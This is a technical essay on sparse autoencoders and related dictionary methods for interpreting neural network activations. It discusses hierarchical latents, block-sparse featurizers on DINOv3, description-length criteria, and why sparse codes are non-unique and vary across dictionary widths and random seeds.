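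A shorter code would not show that the hierarchy makes sense. One latent in a Tree SAE fired on 20% of tokens and had no meaning that Cao and colleagues could identify, but many specific latents fired only when it did. Using it as their parent would save bits. A child that is on for 0.1% of tokens takes 0.0114 bits per token to send separately, but only 0.0091 if the sender can skip it on the 80% of tokens where the parent is off. Another parent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat" appeared to be its child because the parent was also weakly active on those words.

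Cao and colleagues therefore add a second test for whether two latents are parent and child. They train a probe to find the direction of the child's concept and require both latents' directions to align with it. The political latent and its supposed parent fail this test. Description length can't replace the test, because it depends on when latents fire and not on what they have in common.

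## Concepts with internal dimensions: single directions against blocks in an image model

Some concepts vary continuously. A curved line in an image can face in any direction, and a network may represent this orientation as a circle in its activations, with similar angles at nearby points. An SAE latent has one direction and one value, so a single latent can't reconstruct the whole circle. The dictionary needs several latents, and the number depends on how many can be active at once.

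Suppose the circle has radius 1 and only one latent may be active at a time. Keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere then takes 32 evenly spaced latents, and halving the error roughly doubles the number. If two latents may be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly. The 32 latents score better on L0, because only one is active on each input.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Suppose a concept varies in $m$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and at most $s$ latents may be active for it, with $s$ smaller than $m$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

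$$C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-s)/s}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a sphere in three dimensions and one active latent, the exponent is 2, so halving the error quadruples the number. Once $s$ reaches $m$, a fixed set of $m$ directions is enough (if values may be negative).

The proof assumes that the concept fills a whole patch of directions in its $m$ dimensions. A helix doesn't, because it is a thin curve even though it spans three dimensions, so the number of latents needed to cover it one latent at a time grows only as fast as for the circle. The limit $s$ also applies to each concept separately. An SAE with 65 active latents could use two or three of them for orientation, so the bound alone does not show that the SAE will split the circle.

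### Why an L1 penalty adds more pieces

Dalili and Mahdavi's second result concerns which dictionaries have a lower training loss. Suppose two perpendicular latents already span the plane of the circle, and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the L1 norm of the latent values. Exact reconstruction of a point at 45 degrees needs a value of 0.71 from each latent. The penalty shrinks both values to 0.61, and the loss is 0.131. With an added latent at 45 degrees, the dictionary can represent the point using only that latent, at a value of 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.095.

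Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the concept's subspace lowers the average loss, provided the penalty is not too large, because the new latent helps on some inputs and can stay off on the rest. They assume that inputs are spread evenly over the circle or sphere and that every input gets the best possible latent values. In Dorrell's analysis, the end point of adding directions is a separate latent for every direction in which the data lie.

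The L1 result does not cover TopK training, as Dalili and Mahdavi state. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to shrink the values. The covering bound still applies to its dictionary but doesn't determine which dictionary training will find.

An experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi suggests that TopK SAEs split concepts when L0 is too small. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations, each the sum of four concepts with up to 16 dimensions. At an L0 of 64, the SAE used about 32 latents for a 16-dimensional concept, or two per dimension, presumably one for each sign. At an L0 of 32, it used 647 and explained only 47% of the concept's variance. Four-dimensional concepts took about eight latents at both L0 values.

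Too many active latents can also fragment a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with four concepts active at a time. A small, fixed group of latents was most likely to capture a whole concept when L0 was near 4. At higher L0, many redundant latents fired for each point, only some of them specific to one part of the concept. The researchers call this dilution. They also found curved arrangements of ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, so continuous concepts are not limited to images.

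### One switch for several directions

*Structuring Sparsity*, a paper led by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes dictionaries whose directions switch on in groups. These block-sparse featurizers have $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. For each block, the encoder computes $b$ values, which may be negative, and then their length (the square root of the sum of their squares). It keeps the values in the $k$ blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the rest to zero.

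A block with two directions can represent the whole orientation circle. As the angle changes, the block's two values change but the length of the vector they form stays the same, so splitting the circle would not reduce the number of active blocks. An SAE corresponds to $b = 1$, except that ordinary SAEs don't allow negative values.

The team built three versions. The Grassmannian version makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The Vanilla version learns the encoder and decoder separately, and the Group Lasso version replaces the fixed $k$ with a penalty on the blocks' lengths.

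Counting active blocks can't determine how large a block should be, because a single block with as many directions as the activation has dimensions would reconstruct everything perfectly with a count of 1. The team therefore uses description length instead.

### Four terms

The description of an activation has four parts:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2 \binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{L(\text{Dec})}{N}$$

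The first term gives the bits needed to specify which blocks are active. Unlike the simpler bound used for GPT-2, it doesn't charge for their order. With 1,000 blocks of three directions and 10 blocks active, it is

$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000}{10} \approx 78 \text{ bits}$$

An SAE with the same 3,000 directions and 30 active values would need

$$\log_2 \binom{3{,}000}{30} \approx 239 \text{ bits}$$

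The block code saves 161 bits because the receiver knows in advance which directions switch on together.

The second term covers the values inside the active blocks. For each block, the team measures how often it fires, $p_g$, and the variance $\sigma^2_{gj}$ along each of its principal axes when it does. The number of bits is

$$L_\delta(z) = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2_{gj}}{\delta}$$

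where $\delta$ is the tolerated squared error per number, and an axis whose variance is below $\delta$ adds nothing. If a block has variances of $16\delta$, $4\delta$ and $0.5\delta$, its values take 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 bits each time it fires. In practice, the team replaces the ratio inside the logarithm with one plus the ratio, which avoids a sudden change at $\delta$ and gives 3.5 bits here.

The third term applies the same formula to the residual, using the variances along its principal axes. The fourth spreads the dictionary over $N$ inputs:

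$$\frac{L(\text{Dec})}{N} = \frac{G\, b\, (d-b)}{2N} \log_2 N$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the activation, and specifying a $b$-dimensional subspace takes $b(d-b)$ numbers. For a dictionary the size of the GPT-2 one and 300 million inputs, this is again about 0.9 bits per input.

Under this code, a block doesn't always take fewer bits than many single latents. Suppose the orientation circle is relevant to 1% of inputs and always has the same strength. Sending the 32 latents as separate on-or-off variables takes 0.131 bits per input. A two-dimensional block with the same average error takes 0.164 bits: 0.081 for whether it is on and 0.083 for its two values. The formula allows those values to lie anywhere in the plane, so it includes bits for a radius that never changes.

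If the strength varies too, each of the 32 latents also needs a value, and the two codes are about the same length. The extra 30 directions add few bits per input once there are enough inputs. So description length may penalize splitting a rare circular concept only slightly, even though a reader would have to identify 32 latents instead of one block.

### DINOv3

The main test used DINOv3, an image model from Meta that represents each patch of an image as 768 numbers. To set the tolerance, the Goodfire team rounded these numbers more and more coarsely and gave them to simple classifiers trained on the originals. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling the parts of an image) barely dropped until the rounded numbers explained less than about 80% of the variance (an $R^2$ of 0.8). Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy down to an $R^2$ of about 0.9. The team therefore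 used tolerances of 20% and 10% of the variance, as well as two stricter ones.

This is a better reason than convenience for choosing a tolerance. Rounding may be a lenient test, though, because it spreads small errors over all the numbers, while a sparse dictionary with the same $R^2$ can lose a rare concept entirely.

The team trained 288 dictionaries with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 of them active, and 1 to 32 directions per block. At the 20% tolerance, the Grassmannian version had its shortest descriptions with two to four directions per block. It did better than its one-direction version in every setting. The best block size fell as the number of blocks grew, probably because a wide dictionary can cover a concept with several small blocks.

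The result is less clear for the other versions. For the Vanilla version, the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. The team warns that the minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable.

The comparison with SAEs is also indirect. The published curves hold $G$ and $k$ fixed while $b$ grows, so a dictionary with three directions per block has three times as many directions and active values as the SAE it is compared with. Since the first term is the same for both, the shorter description must come from a smaller residual, not from using fewer bits to name the active directions.

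A closer comparison would be 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 active, against 32,768 single latents, with 64 active. Naming the active blocks takes 164 bits, and naming the active latents takes 664. If the blocks just meet the 20% tolerance, their residual takes at most 384 bits, so even an SAE with perfect reconstruction could not make up the 500-bit difference. A code that exploited which latents tend to fire together would narrow the gap.

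Sending all 768 numbers without a dictionary takes at most 892 bits at the same tolerance. An SAE that uses 664 bits for names has little room left for values and residual, so at loose tolerances a matched SAE may barely compress the activation.

The team also measured how many dimensions each block uses. Their main measure, stable rank, is 1 when all the variation lies along one axis and $b$ when it is spread evenly across the block's $b$ directions. Average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 directions. But stable rank gives little weight to weaker axes. The team also reported effective rank, and by that measure Grassmannian and Vanilla blocks with 16 directions used about ten of them. The average near 3 therefore describes where most of the variation lies, and a block may need more dimensions to represent its concept accurately.

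### Tests with known answers

DINOv3 has no list of true concepts to check against, so the team also made artificial data with 128 concepts, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, with four active at a time. For each concept, the team found the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the concept's contribution that block reconstructed. The three block versions reached an average $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. A TopK SAE reached 0.53, even though the team let it use as many latents per concept as the concept had dimensions.

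The data fit the design exactly, since each activation was a sum of low-dimensional shapes. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found a smaller advantage for blocks on similar data. Blocks averaged 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single SAE latents and up to 0.65 for latents grouped after training. Grouping worked less well when concepts tended to occur together, but the blocks still scored 0.77.

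Some concepts were still split between two blocks, which usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. Providing exactly as many blocks as concepts didn't help. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by skipping any block that overlapped too much with a stronger one already selected, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. They also trained ordinary block dictionaries on DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, and found most of the tested concepts spread over several blocks.

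Curve orientation provides a test in a real network. Earlier researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that each respond to curves facing a narrow range of directions. SAE latents filled some gaps between these neurons, but each latent still covered only a narrow range. The Goodfire team found a single block that stayed active at every orientation, and its activations traced a closed loop as the curve turned.

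The loop was more complicated than a circle. One component went round once per full turn and carried 59% of the variance. Two others went round two and three times per turn and carried 18% and 12%. In a control with only the first component and random noise, the other two each carried about 0.04%, so they were not an artefact of the method.

Each of the three components needs a plane, so together they occupy six dimensions. Yet the stable rank of such a block is at most about 3.4, because at least 29.5% of its variance lies along one axis. A block with three directions would omit part of this representation.

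### Axes and block sizes

The training objective does not determine the axes inside a block. If we rotate the directions and adjust the values to match, the contribution stays exactly the same:

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^\top)(Q D_g)$$

where $D_g$ holds the block's directions and $Q$ is any rotation. Reconstruction can therefore identify the subspace but not a meaningful first or second coordinate within it. The Goodfire team chooses axes after training by ranking them according to how much the block's contributions vary along them. The axis with the most variation need not correspond to anything a person would name.

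A reader must therefore interpret a block's values together. Independent additivity can still hold between blocks, but not between the values inside a block. Interpreting values together seems reasonable for two coordinates on a circle, but less so for 16 values with no obvious shape.

Fixed block sizes can also combine unrelated concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks with three directions that held up to three separate one-dimensional concepts. Each such mixture counts as one item in the block count. They tried using blocks of different sizes in the dictionary, including a version that penalized larger blocks more, but training failed to match concepts to blocks of the right size, even though they had measured that a correct match would have given a lower loss.

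Dalili and Mahdavi instead penalise the number of dimensions each block uses. On artificial data, this reduced blocks matched to one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 dimensions to 4.2, still far more than the one they need, while blocks matched to eight-dimensional concepts stayed near 8.

### Beyond image models

The description-length results for blocks are for vision, and the Goodfire team suspects that its design would not work directly for language. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, blocks also capture the geometry of activations better than single directions do. Dalili and Mahdavi provide the closest test on language models.

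They trained dictionaries with 24,576 directions on GPT-2. Their own dictionary grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active, and they compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 120. The middle column below gives the best result among those three SAEs for each measure.

| Measure | Best single-direction SAE | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
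| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying a family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The families include weekdays, months and colours. A classifier could use one block or up to six latents to identify a member, such as Monday. But Dalili and Mahdavi only considered latents that fired on at least half of a family's examples. This excludes a latent that fires only on "Monday", even though that latent would identify the day best, so the test probably understates how much a reader can learn from an SAE with split concepts.

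The absorption results also need some caution, because the Matryoshka SAE had 35% full absorption on first letters, whereas Bussmann and colleagues had found that this design nearly eliminated absorption in Gemma 2 2B. The difference may come from the model, the training or the higher L0.

The evidence from changing activations is stronger. In Mistral-7B, a larger language model, removing the activation's component in one block's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in sentences that called for one. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. So the model used information in the block, regardless of what the block's internal axes meant.

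Dalili and Mahdavi report no description lengths, but a rough estimate favours the blocks in GPT-2. Naming 20 of 4,096 blocks takes 179 bits, while naming 120 of 24,576 latents takes 1,089. Even with a sign bit added for each of the blocks' 120 values, the blocks take about 790 fewer bits. By the formula for normally distributed numbers, the SAE's residual would need about a quarter of the variance of the blocks' residual to make up that difference. By this estimate, the blocks would have the shorter description even though their written explanations were less accurate.

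## One dictionary, two explanations of the same activation

Even after a researcher has chosen a dictionary, one activation may have more than one explanation in it. Ayonrinde noticed this some months after proposing description length. Two different sets of active latents can add up to the same activation, and L0 and reconstruction error may not favour either. (Separately trained dictionaries also disagree with one another, as Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, but here the dictionary stays fixed.)

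### A tie in L0 and error

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and also a third direction $d_3 = d_2 - \alpha d_1$, where $\alpha$ is greater than −1. Then

$$(\alpha + 1)\, d_1 + d_3 = (\alpha + 1)\, d_1 + d_2 - \alpha d_1 = d_1 + d_2$$

The activation $d_1 + d_2$ therefore has two codes. One uses latents 1 and 2, each with value 1, and the other uses latents 1 and 3, with values $\alpha + 1$ and 1. Both have an L0 of 2 and no error.

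Most SAEs keep every direction at length one, and $d_2 - \alpha d_1$ usually has some other length. Ayonrinde suggests choosing $\alpha$ to allow for this, but that works only if $\alpha$ is twice the cosine similarity of $d_1$ and $d_2$. Otherwise we have to rescale $d_3$ and change the third latent's value to match, which does not affect the argument. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular and $\alpha = 4/3$, for example, the rescaled direction is $d_3 = -0.8\, d_1 + 0.6\, d_2$, and

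$$3 d_1 + 3 d_2 = 7 d_1 + 5 d_3$$

The left side is code A and the right side is code B. The three directions lie in one plane, with $d_2$ between the other two, so latents 1 and 3 can build anything that latents 1 and 2 can.

The choice between the two codes would be harmless if the labels were perfect. Suppose latent 1 means French and latent 2 means legal language. Latent 3 then means "legal language, and even more strongly not French", and adding it to a large amount of French gives a French contract. Ayonrinde points out that real labels are imperfect, and that a small error in a label matters more the further apart the two codes are. Labels are also usually short phrases with no numbers in them. If the label for latent 3 were just "English contracts", code B would explain a French contract as French plus English contracts.

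### The Gemma Scope example

Ayonrinde looked for a real case in Gemma Scope's SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 16 of Gemma 2. With latents 2861, 12998 and 16146 as $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the relation holds approximately for $\alpha = 0.01$. The labels came from Neuronpedia, which publishes automatically written labels for latents. Those for the first two are purely about symbols. If latent 16146 replaces 12998, the explanation is about expressing inability.

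This example came from a few minutes' search on a laptop, and Ayonrinde expects that more striking ones exist, especially in wider SAEs and when more latents are active.

But $\alpha = 0.01$ is very small. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular and the relation is exact, $d_3$ is $d_2$ tilted by about 0.6 degrees, and their cosine similarity is 0.99995. We could replace latent 12998 with 16146, leave latent 2861's value at 1 instead of raising it to 1.01, and add a squared error of only 0.0001 to an activation with a squared length of 2. Latent 2861 therefore has almost no part in the example, and any other latent would have served equally well as $d_1$.

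If the relation holds only approximately, the two codes reconstruct different activations, so there is no tie. The example then shows at most that two nearly identical directions have very different labels.

That would still be a problem for anyone who relies on the labels, but it has a simpler possible explanation. Automatic labels describe the text on which a latent fires, and the encoder determines when it fires. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but different encoder weights, so both labels may accurately describe when their latents fire, but they can't both fully describe what the shared direction does in the network. A convincing example of Ayonrinde's problem would need a larger $\alpha$, so that the two codes differ in more than the name of one latent.

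Such cases are plausible. SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite directions because an ordinary latent can't be negative, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. In the French example, $d_3$ is partly opposite to $d_1$, with a cosine similarity of −0.8.

### When a sparse code is unique

Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. Here the measurements are the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation, and the list is the code, which holds the values of the latents. The standard condition for a unique code, explained in *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing*, is that every set of $2k$ directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If this holds, an activation has at most one code with $k$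 or fewer active latents.

The reason is simple. If two codes with at most $k$ active latents give the same activation, their difference involves at most $2k$ latents and decodes to zero, so those directions are dependent. In the French example the difference is

$$4 d_1 - 3 d_2 + 5 d_3 = 0$$

The size of the smallest dependent set is called the spark of the dictionary, so the condition is

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spark}$$

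The French dictionary has a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single latent.

Bloom's layer-8 SAE has an L0 of about 65, so it would need a spark above 130 to guarantee that an exact code of that size is unique. In 768 dimensions, random directions almost certainly have a spark of 769, which would make every exact code with up to 384 latents unique. But a trained dictionary isn't random, and just three directions lying in one plane would break the guarantee. Testing every set of 130 latents out of 25,000 would take more than $10^{350}$ checks, and no efficient method for computing the spark is known.

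An easier test uses the mutual coherence $\mu$, which is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring the sign. A code is certain to be unique if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

There is a limit to how small $\mu$ can be, because 24,576 directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives this limit, known as the Welch bound. For $D$ directions in $m$ dimensions,

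$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{D - m}{m(D - 1)}}$$

For Bloom's SAE, the right side is 0.0355, so even an ideal dictionary of that size would have a guarantee only up to 14 active latents. A guarantee for 65 needs $\mu$ below 1/129, which at this width would take about 9,900 dimensions. An L0 of 65 can therefore satisfy the spark condition but not the coherence condition, which is the only one of the two that anyone can check.

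Failing the coherence test does not prove that a particular activation has two codes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a single large overlap can make $\mu$ misleadingly high, so it instead uses the Babel function, which sums a direction's overlaps with a group of others. SAEs that select latents by matching pursuit had more overlap across the whole dictionary than other SAEs, but less among the latents they used together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found the same on language models.

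### Codes within the error tolerance

Both conditions assume exact reconstruction, which real SAEs do not achieve. Once some error is acceptable, uniqueness also requires that different codes decode to clearly different activations. The usual condition for this is the restricted isometry property,

$$(1 - \delta)\,\|z\|^2 \leq \|\text{Dec}(z)\|^2 \leq (1 + \delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for all sparse $z$, with the decoder's offset left out. If two codes $z$ and $z'$ each leave a squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, their reconstructions differ by at most $4\varepsilon$ in squared distance. When the property holds for the combined latents of both codes, this gives

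$$\|z - z'\|^2 \leq \frac{4\varepsilon}{1 - \delta}$$

Bloom's SAE leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained, so for an activation with squared length 1, the right side is $0.28/(1 - \delta)$. If the 65 active latents all have similar values, exchanging one for a different latent changes the left side by about 0.029. Even if $\delta$ were 0, the bound would allow up to nine exchanges. For a typical set of 130 random directions in 768 dimensions, $1 - \delta$ is about 0.35, and the bound allows up to 28. The true number of exchangeable latents may be much smaller, but the theory doesn't rule out two equally accurate explanations that share little more than half of their latents.

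Nelson and colleagues construct a worst-case dictionary and prove that for every continuous encoder, there is another encoder with the same error tolerance and the same limit on active latents that activates different latents on some inputs. All the dictionary's directions lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, so it couldn't reconstruct varied activations. The result shows that a stable dictionary is not enough for stable explanations, but it doesn't show how often trained SAEs have this problem.

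To measure real dictionaries, they check only sets of latents that are likely to compete. For each input, they take the $2k$ latents with the largest values before the encoder discards any, and add up each latent's squared cosine similarities with the rest. An SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, trained on Pythia-160M averaged 0.183. Random directions would give about 0.10. A penalty on this quantity lowered it to 0.114 in a version of the SAE that also allowed negative values. The average can be low even when a few sets overlap badly, so it doesn't give a value for $\delta$.

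### Taking the encoder's answer

In practice, people use whichever code the encoder outputs. Ayonrinde considers this arbitrary, since encoders trained for the same decoder with different random seeds could produce different codes. In one set of experiments, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) discarded the encoder, kept the trained dictionary, and searched for each code with an iterative algorithm called gradient pursuit. This let the researchers vary L0 without retraining.

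The encoder is a shortcut for a search of this kind. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes it as giving up some precision in order to compute a code in a single pass. The simplest encoder would measure how far the activation points along each latent's direction. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows why that isn't enough, even with the true dictionary:

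$$d_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j$$

A latent's measurement is its true value plus interference from every other active latent that overlaps with it. Suppose 65 of 25,000 random directions in 768 dimensions are active, each with value 1. The interference is typically about 0.29, positive or negative, so around seven latents that should be off will measure 1 or more by chance. A trained encoder can reduce this with separate weights and thresholds, but a single pass can't determine which active latents account for which part of the activation.

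The type of encoder also matters. According to the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, each type restricts the codes it can produce and succeeds only if the concepts in the data are organised in a way that fits those restrictions.

Nelson and colleagues compared encoders with a search algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit. On artificial data, two training runs of an SAE that allows negative values learned nearly the same dictionary. The search chose mostly the same latents in both runs (91% agreement), while the ordinary encoders reached only 49% agreement. Agreement rose to 99.7% with an encoder that refines its code over five steps and was trained with the penalty on overlap. On Pythia-160M, the ordinary encoders had higher agreement than the search (63% versus 40%), so a better search algorithm does not always choose codes more consistently.

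Another argument for the encoder, which Ayonrinde does not consider, is that the labels describe the inputs on which the encoder activates each latent. Someone who finds a different code by another method is using those labels for cases they were not written to describe. This is compatible with Ayonrinde's practical advice that people who build on SAEs can probably keep treating the encoder's values as correct.

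### Choosing the lowest L1

Another option is to choose the code with the smallest L1. Sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs derive, does much the same when it minimises the error plus an L1 penalty for each input, with the dictionary fixed. Like SAEs, such methods usually keep directions at length one, as *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) notes. In the French example, L1 is 6 for code A and 12 for code B, so this criterion selects A.

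Ayonrinde asks why anyone should use L1 instead of another measure, such as the sum of squares. The two can rank codes differently. If one code has values 2 and 0.1 and another has 1.2 and 1.2, L1 is lower for the first and the sum of squares is lower for the second. Ayonrinde suggests a possible defence of L1, that features may behave linearly only near zero, so a code with small values is safer to interpret. But this defence makes L1 a third criterion, in addition to error and L0.

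For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, this objection seems weak because the penalty is already part of the criterion. A bigger problem is that L1 favours merged latents, as in the three-neuron example. If the dictionary also had a latent with direction $0.6\, d_1 + 0.8\, d_2$, a third code with 3.75 of that latent and 0.75 of $d_1$ would have an L1 of 4.5, lower than code A's.

### Choosing the shortest description

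Ayonrinde prefers description length. L0 is always a whole number for a single activation, so two explanations often tie. Description length also depends on how probable each value is, because an outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode.

Suppose that latents 1, 2 and 3 each fire on 1% of tokens, and that the sender rounds sizes to whole numbers. When latent 1 fires, its size is 3 with probability 1/4 and 7 with probability 1/32. When latent 2 fires, its size is 3 with probability 1/4, and when latent 3 fires, its size is 5 with probability 1/8.

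| Code | Bits for which latents fire | Bits for their sizes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: latents 1 and 2, sizes 3 and 3 | 13.3 | 2 + 2 | 17.3 |
| B: latents 1 and 3, sizes 7 and 5 | 13.3 | 5 + 3 | 21.3 |

Code A is 4 bits shorter. Ayonrinde's illustration compares only the sizes, but code length also depends on how often each latent fires. If latent 2 fires on 0.01% of tokens, code A grows to 23.9 bits and code B is shorter.

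The method needs a known distribution for every latent, which comes from running some encoder over a dataset, so the choice between codes is partly circular. An encoder that always used latents 1 and 3 for French contracts would make sizes 7 and 5 common and latent 2 rare, and the same calculation would then favour code B. Comparing the total description length of whole encoders over the dataset would avoid this circularity, but it requires searching over encoders instead of quickly comparing two codes.

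If the sender rounds so coarsely that 3, 5 and 7 fall into one bin, the sizes may no longer distinguish the codes. When rounding is already fine, halving the bin width adds about one bit to each value, so the difference in length between two codes with the same L0 stays about the same.

The method also does not guarantee a single best code, since two codes can have equally probable sizes and latents. Ayonrinde claims only that description length "generally provides uniqueness" and accepts that other solutions may exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later made the stronger claim that the method solved the problem.

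Even a unique shortest code may not match how the network uses the activation. Codes A and B add up to the same vector, so the later layers receive the same input either way, while the bit count depends on the text in the dataset and the sender's coding scheme. The choice of code matters when someone intervenes on a latent. Switching off latent 1 to remove French leaves $3d_2$ under code A, which represents only legal language, but it leaves $5d_3 = -4d_1 + 3d_2$ under code B. The activation then points away from French more strongly than it originally pointed towards it.

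## Different dictionaries for the same activations

The two codes for a French contract used the same dictionary. SAEs trained on the same activations also learn different dictionaries, because researchers choose different widths and training starts from random weights. A criterion that singled out one explanation would have to choose both a dictionary and a code.

### Moving latents between widths

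In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether any width gives a unique set of latents that is complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no latent divides into smaller ones). They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Their method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and the stitched SAE adds it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and can insert it only if they remove the smaller SAE's latents that it overlaps with. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by their cosine similarity to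 the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary. Latents below 0.7 count as novel for GPT-2, and the threshold for Gemma is 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fires, the smallest SAE has an error of 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. Adding these 657 latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two SAEs. So a narrow dictionary leaves some things out, rather than only describing the same things more coarsely.

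Swapping in the reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0. It also lowered the error on average in the main experiment, although according to an appendix caption, swaps generally raise it. Some of these latents were finer versions of one latent in the smaller SAE, as in ordinary feature splitting. Others each resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". Such combinations lower L0, as the "both" latent did for French contracts.

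To see whether latents in a large dictionary can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, the meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents' directions were close to those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

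A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the other four candidates were random, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that its parts lack, unlike the "both" latent, which was exactly the sum of two others.

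### Which width the criteria would choose

The eight GPT-2 SAEs, all trained with the same sparsity penalty, allow a rough test of what description length would select. The fourth column below uses the simple bound with 7 bits per value. The last column adds the bits for the residual, using the formula for normally distributed numbers, and shows the total as a difference from that of the narrowest SAE.

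| Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Bits from the bound | Change in total with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 | −2 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | +3 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | −10 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | −25 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 | −54 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | −75 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | −30 |

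As with the two narrowest dictionaries alone, a fixed error tolerance determines the choice. The narrowest dictionary that meets it always has the shortest description, because the bits rise with each increase in width. If the description includes the residual, the total is shortest at 49,152 latents, and adding the bits for the dictionary itself (less than 2 per token over 300 million tokens) does not change this. The exact minimum is uncertain, because the bound is crude and there is only one sparsity setting per width. But this is the same dictionary that the meta-SAE decomposed, so the width with the shortest description need not have atomic latents.

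Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of atomic units, and advise researchers to try several widths and choose by task. Their tests suggest that this choice will be difficult. When they classified texts using the best single latent, the effect of width on accuracy varied across eight datasets. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, scores generally fell as the dictionary widened. They acknowledge having no method for finding the right width for a given task.

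### Two random seeds

Even at a fixed width, the learned dictionary depends on the seed, which sets the random starting weights. Leask and colleagues found little evidence of this, as 94% of the latents in one GPT-2 SAE had a close counterpart in another of the same width. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports much less agreement.

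Latents have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%.

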